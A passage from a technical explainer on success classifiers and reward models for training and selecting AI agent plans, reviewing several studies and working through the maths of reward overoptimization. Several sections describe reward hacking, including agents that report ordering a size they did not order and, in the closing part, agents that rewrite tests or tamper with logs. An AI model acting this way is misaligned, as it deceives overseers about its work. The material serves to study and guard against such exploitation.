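With 1:8 training data and a planner that succeeds half the time, the odds rise eightfold, so a score of 0.20 becomes 0.67. The order of the scores doesn't change, which fits the nearly constant AUC. The explanation is incomplete, since the 1:2 classifier is worse calibrated than the 1:4 one.

Shum and colleagues settled on training data with two successes for every failure. A developer whose planner succeeds on 30% of tasks shouldn't copy that ratio without checking, because reaching it would mean discarding most of the failures, and the classifier's scores would then be too high for that planner.

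Training on a mixture of attempts from several planners raised AUC slightly. Classifiers trained on the scored planner's own attempts reached AUCs of 0.785 on Flash and 0.727 on Max, compared with 0.778 and 0.728 for those trained on Claude Sonnet 4's attempts and 0.804 and 0.751 for those trained on the mixture. The mixture also cut the calibration error on Flash from 0.148 to 0.033. On Max, however, training on the planner's own attempts gave better calibration and picks, so the main evidence for mixing is the higher AUC.

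### Equal at picking, unequal as rewards

Early in the project, Shum and colleagues had two classifiers, A and B, that looked equally good. Using A to pick the best attempt raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. But when they used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the planner trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

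This could happen because choosing the best attempt uses only the top score in each group, so it didn't expose B's errors among the lower scores, while reinforcement learning uses every score. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Over 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, A consistently gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B often gave low scores to successes and inflated scores to failures.

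This is good evidence that a best-of-$k$ test can't establish that a classifier will work as a reward. It is weaker evidence about which other property matters, because AUC and calibration changed together. Both classifiers learned from 20,000 examples, but A had a 2:1 ratio, several planners and several data sources, while B had a 1:4 ratio, attempts from another planner only, and one source. The recorded differences in training don't fully account for the gap, because in the later experiments changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:4 or dropping the planner mix lowered AUC by less than 0.03 each.

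### Reinforcement learning with a combined reward

For their main experiment, Shum and colleagues added the classifier's score to the result of the unit tests:

$$R = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that passes the tests earns between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails them earns at most 1. The classifier can rank attempts with the same test result but can't lift a failed attempt above one that passed. This limits the damage from its errors and still gives the planner something to learn from when all 16 attempts at a task fail.

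The planner trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on the unit tests alone. Training on the classifier alone gave faster progress at first but weaker progress later. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
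| Tests and classifier | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Classifier only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated classifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The second row is the relevant one for a developer who needs a judge, because that developer usually has no tests to combine with the score. In that row, the classifier alone roughly matched the tests it had learned from, which is encouraging. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the classifier's quality. Shum and colleagues attribute that row's result to poor calibration, but its classifier also had a lower AUC and had learned from only 5,000 examples.

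### Classifiers that write a rationale first

A language model can also explain its verdict before giving it. Hu and Chong trained one to judge software agents this way. They showed GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and had it explain what made the difference. They rewrote the explanations so that each dealt with a single attempt, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,390 of them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of attempts, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the unit tests and −1 when it didn't.

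Accuracy on the test set rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. About 66% of the test attempts were successes, so a program that always answered yes would have matched the first stage. The original model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failures, while the final one recognised 64% of them. The final model accepted 85% of the successes, but it also accepted 36% of the failures, a high false-positive rate for a reward. Hu and Chong haven't yet used it to train a planner.

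The reinforcement-learning stage took about 533 hours on 128 accelerators, while Shum and colleagues trained their one-token classifier on 100,000 examples in about 20 hours on four machines with H100 chips. The difference in hardware is too small to explain that gap. Neither study compares the two designs on the same labels, so there is no direct evidence that writing a rationale improves the verdict. A rationale lets a person see why an attempt passed, but it also tends to remove the graded score, because once the model has written that the jacket is the wrong size, the probability of NO will be close to 1.

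### Distilling GPT-4.1 into a small judge

Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs is called distillation. Yang and colleagues used it to train a small judge on GPT-4.1's labels, and the small judge learned to produce the rationale as well as the verdict. At their price per call, the 12,500 labels would cost about $158, less than a third of what GPT-4.1 costs as the judge in one training run. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the small judge would therefore save more than the labels cost during the first run, not counting the cost of training and hosting the small judge.

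Its 89.8% agreement with GPT-4.1 was higher than that of GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B or WebJudge-7B. As a reward it gave almost the same average result as GPT-4.1, but the average hides some differences:

| Judge during training | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300) | DeepShop (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Distilled 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% |

The DeepShop gain was seven tasks and could easily be chance. The WebVoyager loss was about 31 tasks, at the edge of what chance would produce. The distilled judge therefore seems to have been about as good overall, though it may have been worse on WebVoyager. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did much worse as the judge. The planner trained with it earned a higher training reward than those trained with the other judges, but its measured success was much lower, which Yang and colleagues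 identify as reward hacking. The distilled judge was the same size, so training on GPT-4.1's labels must have made most of the difference.

GPT-4.1's labels can be wrong, and the distilled judge scores lower against human labels. On AgentRewardBench, experts rated 72.8% of the attempts it accepted as successful, and it accepted 72.5% of all the attempts they rated as successful. Yang and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound because the benchmark's records omit the feedback after each action, which their judge was trained to use.

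The agreement rate also doesn't show which judge accepted the attempts they disagreed on. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 92.1%. Together the two figures imply that both judges accepted about 297 of the 500 held-out attempts, both rejected about 152, and they disagreed on 51. The small judge could therefore have accepted anywhere from none to a quarter of the attempts that GPT-4.1 rejected, depending on how many of those 51 it accepted.

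### Hard negatives

A *hard negative* is a failed attempt that looks sound. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asked for the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent searched for dentists, applied the five-star filter correctly and named one 0.2 miles away. But the search was centred on Quincy, a town elsewhere in Washington State, so the 0.2 miles was measured from there.

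If most of the failures in the training set come from agents that crashed or never left the home page, the classifier can tell failures from successes by checking whether the record ends in a confident answer. It will then give the dentist attempt a high score. A planner under training soon stops crashing, so most of its remaining failures are the kind the classifier never learned to recognise.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* gathers hard negatives for its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, in three ways. Most are natural mistakes from running several models on the same task. Others come from fixed rules that break one thing, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call unchanged. For the rest, a language model makes a small edit to the text of a very good attempt without changing the recorded tool calls. The paper then matches good and bad attempts for length and style, so that neither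 reveals which attempt is good.

The last method needs care when the label means success. If an edit changes only what the agent wrote, the agent may still have ordered the right jacket, in which case the correct label is still yes. Changing the request is safer. If the agent correctly ordered a size M, changing the request to an L turns the record into a true failure, provided the agent's text doesn't quote the original size. Natural failures are better still, and the developer can find them by looking for attempts that the judge rejected but the current classifier scores highly. A person can check these first, since the judge will have wrongly rejected some successes.

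### Where reward models fail on plans

Plan-RewardBench contains 1,171 pairs of attempts by tool-using agents. The task is to pick the better attempt in each pair, and random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the best result among six trained reward models that output a single number and the best among twelve language models prompted as judges. In the multi-turn tasks, the user adds or changes requests along the way.

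| Kind of task | Pairs | Best trained reward model | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Recovery from errors | 361 | 75.4% | 74.9% |

On the hard multi-turn tasks, the weakest trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, but there were only 73 pairs, so these figures could be off by ten points or more. Accuracy fell as attempts got longer. On attempts with more than 30 turns, the trained models averaged 52%, barely above chance, and the prompted judges averaged 66%.

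Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. When the user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the attempt that carried out the original request well. Judges also often preferred agents that called an unnecessary tool over agents that answered directly. After an error, they tended to reward any retry, even one that repeated the same failed call. A planner can easily produce useless tool calls and retries, so it would have little trouble exploiting a classifier with the same preferences.

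The planning scores don't translate directly to a success classifier, though. In the published version of *Aligning Agents via Planning*, 53.9% of the rejected planning attempts had redundant calls as their main fault, and 17.6% were too wordy. Such an attempt may still have done what the user asked, in which case a success classifier should score both members of the pair highly. The attempts that were only partly complete (18.9%), used a wrong tool or parameter (5.9%) or invented results (3.8%) are the more useful test. The planning labels are also less certain, because language models produced them and, when two people checked 80 planning pairs, their agreement was the lowest of the four task families.

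The Plan-RewardBench ranking still had some practical value on a separate test of tool use, where several reward models each picked one of four attempts. The top-ranked judge raised the overall score from 48.7 to 55.1, and a mid-ranked trained model raised it to 52.1. A judge that had scored near chance on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.4, about the same as picking at random.

### Tests before the score becomes a reward

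Only the last of these tests requires training a planner. Each test needs attempts at tasks the classifier hasn't seen, with gold labels from careful people or reliable programs.

1. **False positives.** Measure the share of failed attempts that score above the level of a typical success, with a confidence interval, and read the ones that score highest.
2. **Simple rivals.** Compare the classifier with one that always says yes and one that sees only the number of steps. If it barely beats them, it has learned little about success.
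3. **Ranking within tasks.** Compute AUC separately for each task that has both successes and failures, then average. A pooled AUC that is much higher means the classifier mostly recognises easy tasks.
4. **Calibration on the current planner.** Use the planner's own attempts at its own success rate, and look at the individual bins, especially the top one, as well as the total.
5. **Best of $k$.** Increase $k$ from 1 to 32 and check that the gold success rate of the top-scored attempt doesn't start to fall.
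6. **Single violations.** Take correct attempts and break one condition at a time, such as the size, the price or the delivery date. The score should drop each time.
7. **Harmless padding.** Add a pointless tool call, a repeated retry or a confident closing claim. The score shouldn't rise.
8. **Long records and new planners.** Repeat the AUC test on the longest tenth of the attempts and on a planner that supplied no training data.
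9. **A short trial run.** Train the planner briefly and have people or programs check samples of its attempts as it goes. Classifiers A and B differed by only 0.2 points at picking attempts, and the difference that mattered appeared once training began.

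## Using the score to choose and train plans

A developer can use the score without training the planner, by generating several plans for a task and keeping the one that scores highest. The score can also guide a search while the planner is still working, trigger an interruption when an attempt seems to be failing, or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A classifier that works well for one use can do harm in another.

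### Picking the best of several plans

Best-of-$n$ selection, where $n$ is the number of attempts, leaves the planner unchanged, so it also works with commercial models that the developer can't train.

For two attempts, the benefit follows directly from the classifier's AUC. Suppose the planner succeeds at a task with probability $q$, and write $A$ for the AUC among attempts at that task. Both attempts succeed with probability $q^2$. Exactly one succeeds with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the classifier then picks it with probability $A$. The chance of ending up with a success is therefore

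$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)A$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and $A$ is 0.78, this comes to 42%, compared with 30% for a single attempt and 51% for a perfect classifier. If $A$ is 0.5, it comes to 30%, the same as a single attempt, no matter how well the classifier tells easy tasks from hard ones.

With more attempts, a single failure with an inflated score can spoil the choice, so true success can eventually fall as $n$ grows.

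Xia and colleagues used a reward model they had trained to pick one of five attempts by their planner, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Across nine agent tasks, this raised the average score by 8.8 points over a single *greedy* attempt, in which the planner always takes its most probable next token. The score rose from 52.0 to 80.0 on a maze game and from 51.1 to 67.7 on household chores, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles.

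The reward model learned only from the 8-billion-parameter planner's attempts at three of the nine tasks, but it still raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 by 12.6 points. That is encouraging for a developer who expects to replace the planner, though nobody had trained either planner to raise the score the reward model gives.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, built a reward model for selection without collecting any verdicts on success. They assumed that checking an attempt is easier than producing one. A language-model agent attempts a made-up task, and a language model then rewrites the task to match what the agent did. If the agent set out to buy a jacket in size M and bought an L, the new task is to buy an L, and the attempt counts as a success. To get a failure at the same task, the researchers change some of the actions and run the new version.

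They trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used its ratings for best-of-$n$ selection, tree search and Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on what went wrong before trying again. They report consistent improvements with several language models on web, mathematical and scientific tasks. The data take little effort to produce, but a task written to fit an attempt will rarely include a condition that the agent overlooked, which is the kind of failure a developer most needs the classifier to catch.

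Selection also has a practical limit, because an agent that carries out five plans for buying a jacket places five orders. For such tasks, the developer has to score the written plans instead, or stop each attempt at the checkout page and score the record up to that point.

### Searching step by step

A search can use the score before an attempt is complete. In Xia and colleagues' beam search, the planner proposes 25 first actions, the reward model scores the resulting states, and the search keeps the best five. The planner then proposes five next actions from each of these, and the process repeats until all remaining attempts have finished. Beam search had an average score of 63.3, compared with 61.5 for best-of-5, but it did better on five of the nine tasks and worse on four.

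The classifier now has to score unfinished attempts, so it must estimate the value of a state, meaning how likely this planner is to succeed from there. A classifier trained only on finished records has no unfinished attempts in its training data. Xia and colleagues got their training targets by building a tree of possible actions for each task. They sampled up to five next actions from a promising state, continued each one to the end, and averaged the final rewards of the attempts that passed through each state. Their environments supplied those rewards automatically, but a developer who relies on a judge would have to run the judge on every completion.

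A search also needs an environment where the agent can return to an earlier state. That is easy in a simulated household or a maths problem, but in a live shop the agent may not be able to restore a cart or cancel an order.

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) splits each step into a plan and its execution. In a maths problem, the plan might be to write an equation for the total cost, and the execution is the algebra. If a search scores the two together, one arithmetic error can eliminate a good plan, and the search wastes effort executing bad plans. The paper's method, called DREAM, first samples several plans and keeps those that score highest. It then samples several executions of each remaining plan and scores those.

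To label a plan or an execution, the study continued from it five times and marked it positive if at least one continuation reached the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a positive label is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

A plan that works only 13% of the time therefore gets a positive label about half the time. This suits a search that will try several executions, but the score is far too high for a planner that gets one chance. The rule would also be risky with a judge. If the judge accepts 15% of failures at random, a plan that never works still has a 56% chance of a positive label, since $1-0.85^5 \approx 0.56$. Averaging the five verdicts would avoid this.

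DREAM generally beat ordinary beam search, which used the same reward model and plan-and-execution format. Its gains were larger over majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. On the MATH500 benchmark, with roughly 13,000 to 16,000 tokens per problem, majority voting reached 51.4%, while DREAM reached 65.6% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 72.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The planner had 8 billion parameters, so some of the gain with the 32-billion-parameter reward model may come from that model's own ability to solve the problems.

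A second version of DREAM adjusts the number of samples, stopping once enough candidates score above a high threshold and sampling more if none reaches a low one. On 40 competition problems, at about 23,000 tokens each, it solved 60%, compared with 50% for the version with a fixed number of samples and 30% for majority voting. The difference between the two versions is only four problems. Calibration also matters because the thresholds are fixed, so inflated scores would end the search too early.

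### Interrupting an attempt that seems to be failing

A developer might instead watch a single attempt and step in when the classifier predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small critic trained on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at question-answering and tool-use tasks. They labeled each step by whether the whole attempt succeeded. The critic's AUC was 0.94 on tasks kept out of training.

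When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested both versions with and without calibrated scores. The table compares the best of the four results with the same agent without intervention. HotPotQA tests question answering, GAIA tests general assistance, and ALFWorld is a simulated household.

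| Agent | HotPotQA: alone → interrupted | GAIA: alone → interrupted | ALFWorld: alone → interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Picking the best of four versions flatters the method, yet it helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The reason is that an interruption can also ruin an attempt that was going to succeed. Write $q$ for the agent's success rate when left alone, $r$ for the share of failures that interruption turns into successes, and $d$ for the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

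$$\Delta = (1-q)\,r - q\,d$$

In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 without interruption. Interruption turned 7 of the 42 failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures, leaving 54 successes. This gives $r = 7/42 \approx 0.17$ and $d = 11/58 \approx 0.19$. Interruption helps only if the failure rate exceeds $d/(r+d)$, which is 53% here, and the agent's failure rate was 42%. A high failure rate doesn't guarantee that interruption will help. Qwen-3-8B failed on 81% of the GAIA tasks, and interruption still made it perform worse.

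In the ruined attempts, the agent had the right answer almost immediately. One agent, asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, correctly answered "gweilo" at its first step, but after three interruptions it returned Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to interruption, and that better prediction would help little. In their data, the critic also seems weaker than its AUC of 0.94 implies. On 19 tasks where one run succeeded and another failed, it ranked the successful run higher only 9 times. The sample is small, but this result would be expected if much of the AUC came from telling hard tasks from easy ones. Interrupting Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate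 of 49%, close to the 51% with the critic.

A calculation that assumes perfect prediction still gives their conclusion good support. Interrupting only the HotPotQA attempts that were going to fail would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent, while making two attempts and always keeping the better one would have added 6.7 to 11.0. When there is enough computing time for a second attempt, the score therefore seems better used to choose between attempts than to interrupt them.

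A developer who still wants to interrupt can estimate $r$ and $d$ by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruption. In a 50-task ALFWorld pilot, Vasudev and colleagues measured a failure rate of 89% and a break-even point of 82%, and correctly predicted that interrupting would help. Their estimate of $d$ is rough, though, because a single run of 50 tasks contained only about five successes.

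### Training the planner with GRPO

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the planner itself. GRPO, which *Part I* (2025) credits to the DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues (2024), calculates a plan's advantage as the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. It then assigns that advantage to every token in the plan. If an agent searches well for the jacket but orders the wrong size, training makes the good searches less likely along with the bad order. Only comparison with many other attempts can distinguish the good searches from the bad order.

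The table gives the advantages for three invented groups of four plans.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.304 | 1.15, 0.82, −0.82, −1.15 |
| 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |

In the second group, the classifier scores all four plans as almost certain failures, yet the first plan gets a larger advantage than any plan in the first group. A difference of two or three hundredths may be noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes the same effect with right-or-wrong rewards, where GRPO gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A developer could skip groups whose scores barely differ.

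Training requires more of the classifier than selection does, because every score in the group affects the update. The classifier must also keep ranking plans correctly as the planner's output changes.

### TraceLift: rewarding plans that help the executor

Han and colleagues developed TraceLift, a reward that limits how much the planner can gain from the score alone. Their planner writes a short reasoning trace, or plan, for a maths or coding problem, and a fixed executor turns it into an answer or a program. A sound plan can still fail to help the executor. For example, a plan that defines the Fibonacci numbers recursively is mathematically correct, but an executor that follows it may write a program too slow to pass the tests.

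The reward model's training data started with 3,000 coding problems and 3,000 school maths problems, each with a reference trace. A language model made flawed variants of these traces by adding seven kinds of error per subject, such as a missing edge case, an off-by-one error or a confusion of units. A judge model then scored the traces from 0 to 10 on five criteria, including whether the steps were coherent and whether they supported the final result. The scores therefore measure the quality of the reasoning rather than success. The judge was given the correct result, but the reward model is given only the problem and the trace.

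On held-out maths problems, the reward model ranked the reference above the flawed variant in 99% of pairs. This was an easy test, because the process that produced the flaws in these variants also produced the flaws in the model's training data. A planner's own mistakes may look quite different.

During planner training, the executor attempts each problem three times with the trace and three times without it. Write $V$ for the result of a program check (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), $m$ for the reward model's score, and $\hat q$ and $\hat q_0$ for the executor's success rates with and without the trace. The reward is

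$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,m\,(\hat q - \hat q_0)$$

Suppose a trace scores 0.9, the executor's result passes, and the trace raises the success rate from one in three to three in three. The reward is $0.5 + 0.5(0.9)(0.67) = 0.80$. If a trace with the same score leads to a failure and lowers the success rate from two in three to one in three, the reward is −0.15. With a score of 0.2 and the same drop in success rate, the reward would be −0.03, so a higher score increases the penalty for a harmful trace.

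Averaged over the executor's randomness, with true success rates $q$ and $q_0$, the reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.5\,q_0 + 0.5\,(1+m)(q-q_0)$$

The first term is the same for every trace written for a problem, so GRPO subtracts it. The remaining term is the trace's benefit multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1. A high score can at most double the credit for a useful trace, and it adds no credit to a trace that doesn't change the executor's success rate.

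Han and colleagues trained planners from three model families and compared TraceLift with a reward based only on the program check. Each planner's executor came from the same model family. Each figure is the average success rate over four benchmarks.

| Planner | Subject | Before training | Program check only | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 46.5% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
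| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Maths | 12.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 71.2% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

TraceLift did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Much of the largest gain came from the SVAMP word problems, where accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.7%. These runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Han and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, the gain in maths shrank to 1.8 points, while the gain in code stayed at 2.4. Longer traces don't explain the improvement, since Qwen2.5-7B's traces late in training averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with the program check alone.

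They also removed or replaced parts of the reward for Qwen2.5-7B on code:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| TraceLift | 54.89% |
| Quality × benefit, without the program check | 52.69% |
| Program check only | 52.28% |
| Program check + quality, without the benefit | 51.55% |
| TraceLift with a directly prompted judge | 51.54% |

Simply adding the quality score to the program check did slightly worse than using the check alone, so developers shouldn't assume that adding a learned score to a reliable check can't hurt. Shum and colleagues did get a gain by adding their classifier's score to unit tests, but their classifier predicted success, while the quality score predicts a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

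The last row uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, with the same rubric. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 sampled traces (95.5%), so its scores hardly distinguished one plan from another. This is further evidence against prompting a small model as the judge, but a much stronger judge might avoid this problem.

That row also casts doubt on the size of the effects. With $m$ almost always 1, the reward is close to $0.5V + 0.5(\hat q - \hat q_0)$. On average this ranks plans exactly as the program check does, and it should be less noisy because it uses more executor runs. It should therefore have done at least as well as the program check alone, but it scored 0.7 points lower. The results also varied oddly with the number of runs. One run each with and without the trace gave 53.8%, three gave 54.9% and five gave 53.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that too much averaging weakens the signal.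 Differences of about a point may also be due to chance, in which case the consistent direction across three families is better evidence than any single gap.

The planners had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a program could check every result. The experiments don't show whether TraceLift works for larger planners, for plans that take dozens of steps on a website, or with an executor from another model family. Measuring the benefit would also be difficult on a live site, because running the jacket plan three times could place three orders.

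They also did not test what happens when a judge replaces the program check. If the judge's errors are random, with recall $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, a true benefit of $q-q_0$ is measured as $(t-f)(q-q_0)$ on average. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15%, a true benefit of 0.20 would appear as 0.15, which is smaller but still positive. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the judge can't see sizes, a plan that has the executor order whatever size is in stock will raise the acceptance rate, and the reward will count that as a benefit.

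## How planners exploit a learned score

A plan can score highly because it is good or because the classifier overrates it. Picking plans by score, or training the planner to raise the score, favours both kinds. The resulting plans are therefore overrated more often than the original ones, and stronger selection can increase the overrated share further. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the classifier, because the selection or training already favours high scores.

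### A rare error becomes common

Suppose a planner's attempts at the jacket task fall into three groups:

| Kind of plan | Share of output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 30% | 0.90 |
| Plain failures, such as never leaving the home page | 68% | 0.10 |
| Convincing failures, such as ordering an L and reporting an M | 2% | 0.95 |

This classifier looks excellent on ordinary tests. It ranks the sound plan above the failed one in 68 of 70 pairs, an AUC of 0.97. Its calibration error is only 0.08 with scores split into two bins at 0.5.

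Now train the planner on this score. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the planner close to its original behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the original planner produces plan $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability after training. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two planners differ, in units called nats, and is zero when they behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

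To find the best possible $\pi$, combine the two terms into one sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}} = \beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Each plan's new share is proportional to its old share times $e^{s/\beta}$. The table applies this to the three groups.

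| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Sound plans | Convincing failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 30% | 2% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 48% | 3% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 1.73 | 55% | 45% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 9% | 91% | 0.95 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because sound plans score 0.80 higher than plain failures. At $\beta = 0.1$ that difference multiplies the odds of a sound plan over a plain failure by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, and the plain failures all but disappear. The only difference left is then the 0.05 by which convincing failures outscore sound plans. Their ratio is

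$$\frac{\text{convincing failures}}{\text{sound plans}} = \frac{0.02}{0.30}\,e^{0.05/\beta}$$

which passes 1 when $\beta$ falls below about 0.018. True success peaks at 91%, near $\beta = 0.135$. The mean score keeps rising all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress while true success falls from 90% to 9%.

GRPO speeds up this last stage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a group of eight attempts has two sound plans, five plain failures and one convincing failure. The advantages are 1.25 for each sound plan, −0.77 for each plain failure and 1.37 for the convincing failure, so the update is correct for every attempt except the convincing failure. Later in training, a group might contain seven sound plans and one convincing failure, with advantages of −0.38 for each sound plan and 2.65 for the convincing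 failure. The update now makes sound plans less likely because they score 0.05 lower than the convincing failure.

### The same plans under best-of-$n$

Selection can do the same damage without any training. Best-of-$n$ ends in success only if the $n$ plans include no convincing failure and at least one sound plan. The chance of no convincing failure is $0.98^n$, and the chance that all $n$ are plain failures is $0.68^n$, so the success rate is

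$$0.98^n - 0.68^n$$

This is 30% for one plan, about 80% for ten, 55% for thirty and 13% for a hundred. The average score of the chosen plan rises from 0.36 to 0.94 over the same range.

A developer who checked the chosen plans against gold labels up to $n=32$ would see the decline, since success would have fallen to 52%. The same check would miss rarer errors. If only one plan in a thousand were a convincing failure, best-of-32 would succeed 97% of the time, but under the KL formula with $\beta=0.005$, about 99% of the trained planner's output would still be convincing failures.

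### Errors present from the start and errors on new plans

The convincing failures in this example existed before training. The developer could audit 500 of the planner's attempts, which would probably include about ten of these failures, then relabel the failures and retrain the classifier.

Other errors involve plans that the original planner almost never produced. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw and scores 1.00. A few thousand labelled attempts almost certainly won't include one, and best-of-100 will almost never sample one. Yet under the formula, such plans make up about half of the output at $\beta=0.005$. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training can only reinforce plans that it samples. But each update changes what the planner samples next, so training can reach such plans through intermediate ones, whereas best-of-$n$ always samples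 from the original planner.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, draw a similar distinction using terms from an earlier classification of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Suppose the score $s$ is true quality plus independent noise with mean zero, and both are normally distributed. Among plans with a given score, the average true quality is then

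$$\mu + \frac{v_q}{v_q+v_z}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average true quality of all plans, $v_q$ is the variance of true quality and $v_z$ is the variance of the noise.

If the noise has a third as much variance as true quality, three quarters of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. Noise of this kind makes the true gain smaller than the gain in score but never turns it into a loss.

*Extremal* Goodhart comes from plans outside the classifier's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and training against it then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. A classifier for shopping agents might similarly learn that agents tend to succeed when they reopen the product page to check it, and then give a very high score to an agent that reopens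 it sixty times. A planner that can act on its surroundings can go further and change the evidence that the evaluator receives. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes cases in which agents rewrite tests or tamper with logs.

An error that was present from the start can still be harmful. In the worked example, the error affects one recognisable kind of plan. Training can make plans of that kind more common, and true success collapses even though no new kind of plan appears.

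### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than people could supply, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its ratings as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised language models to score highly on the proxies.

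They plotted the true reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-$n$, that divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

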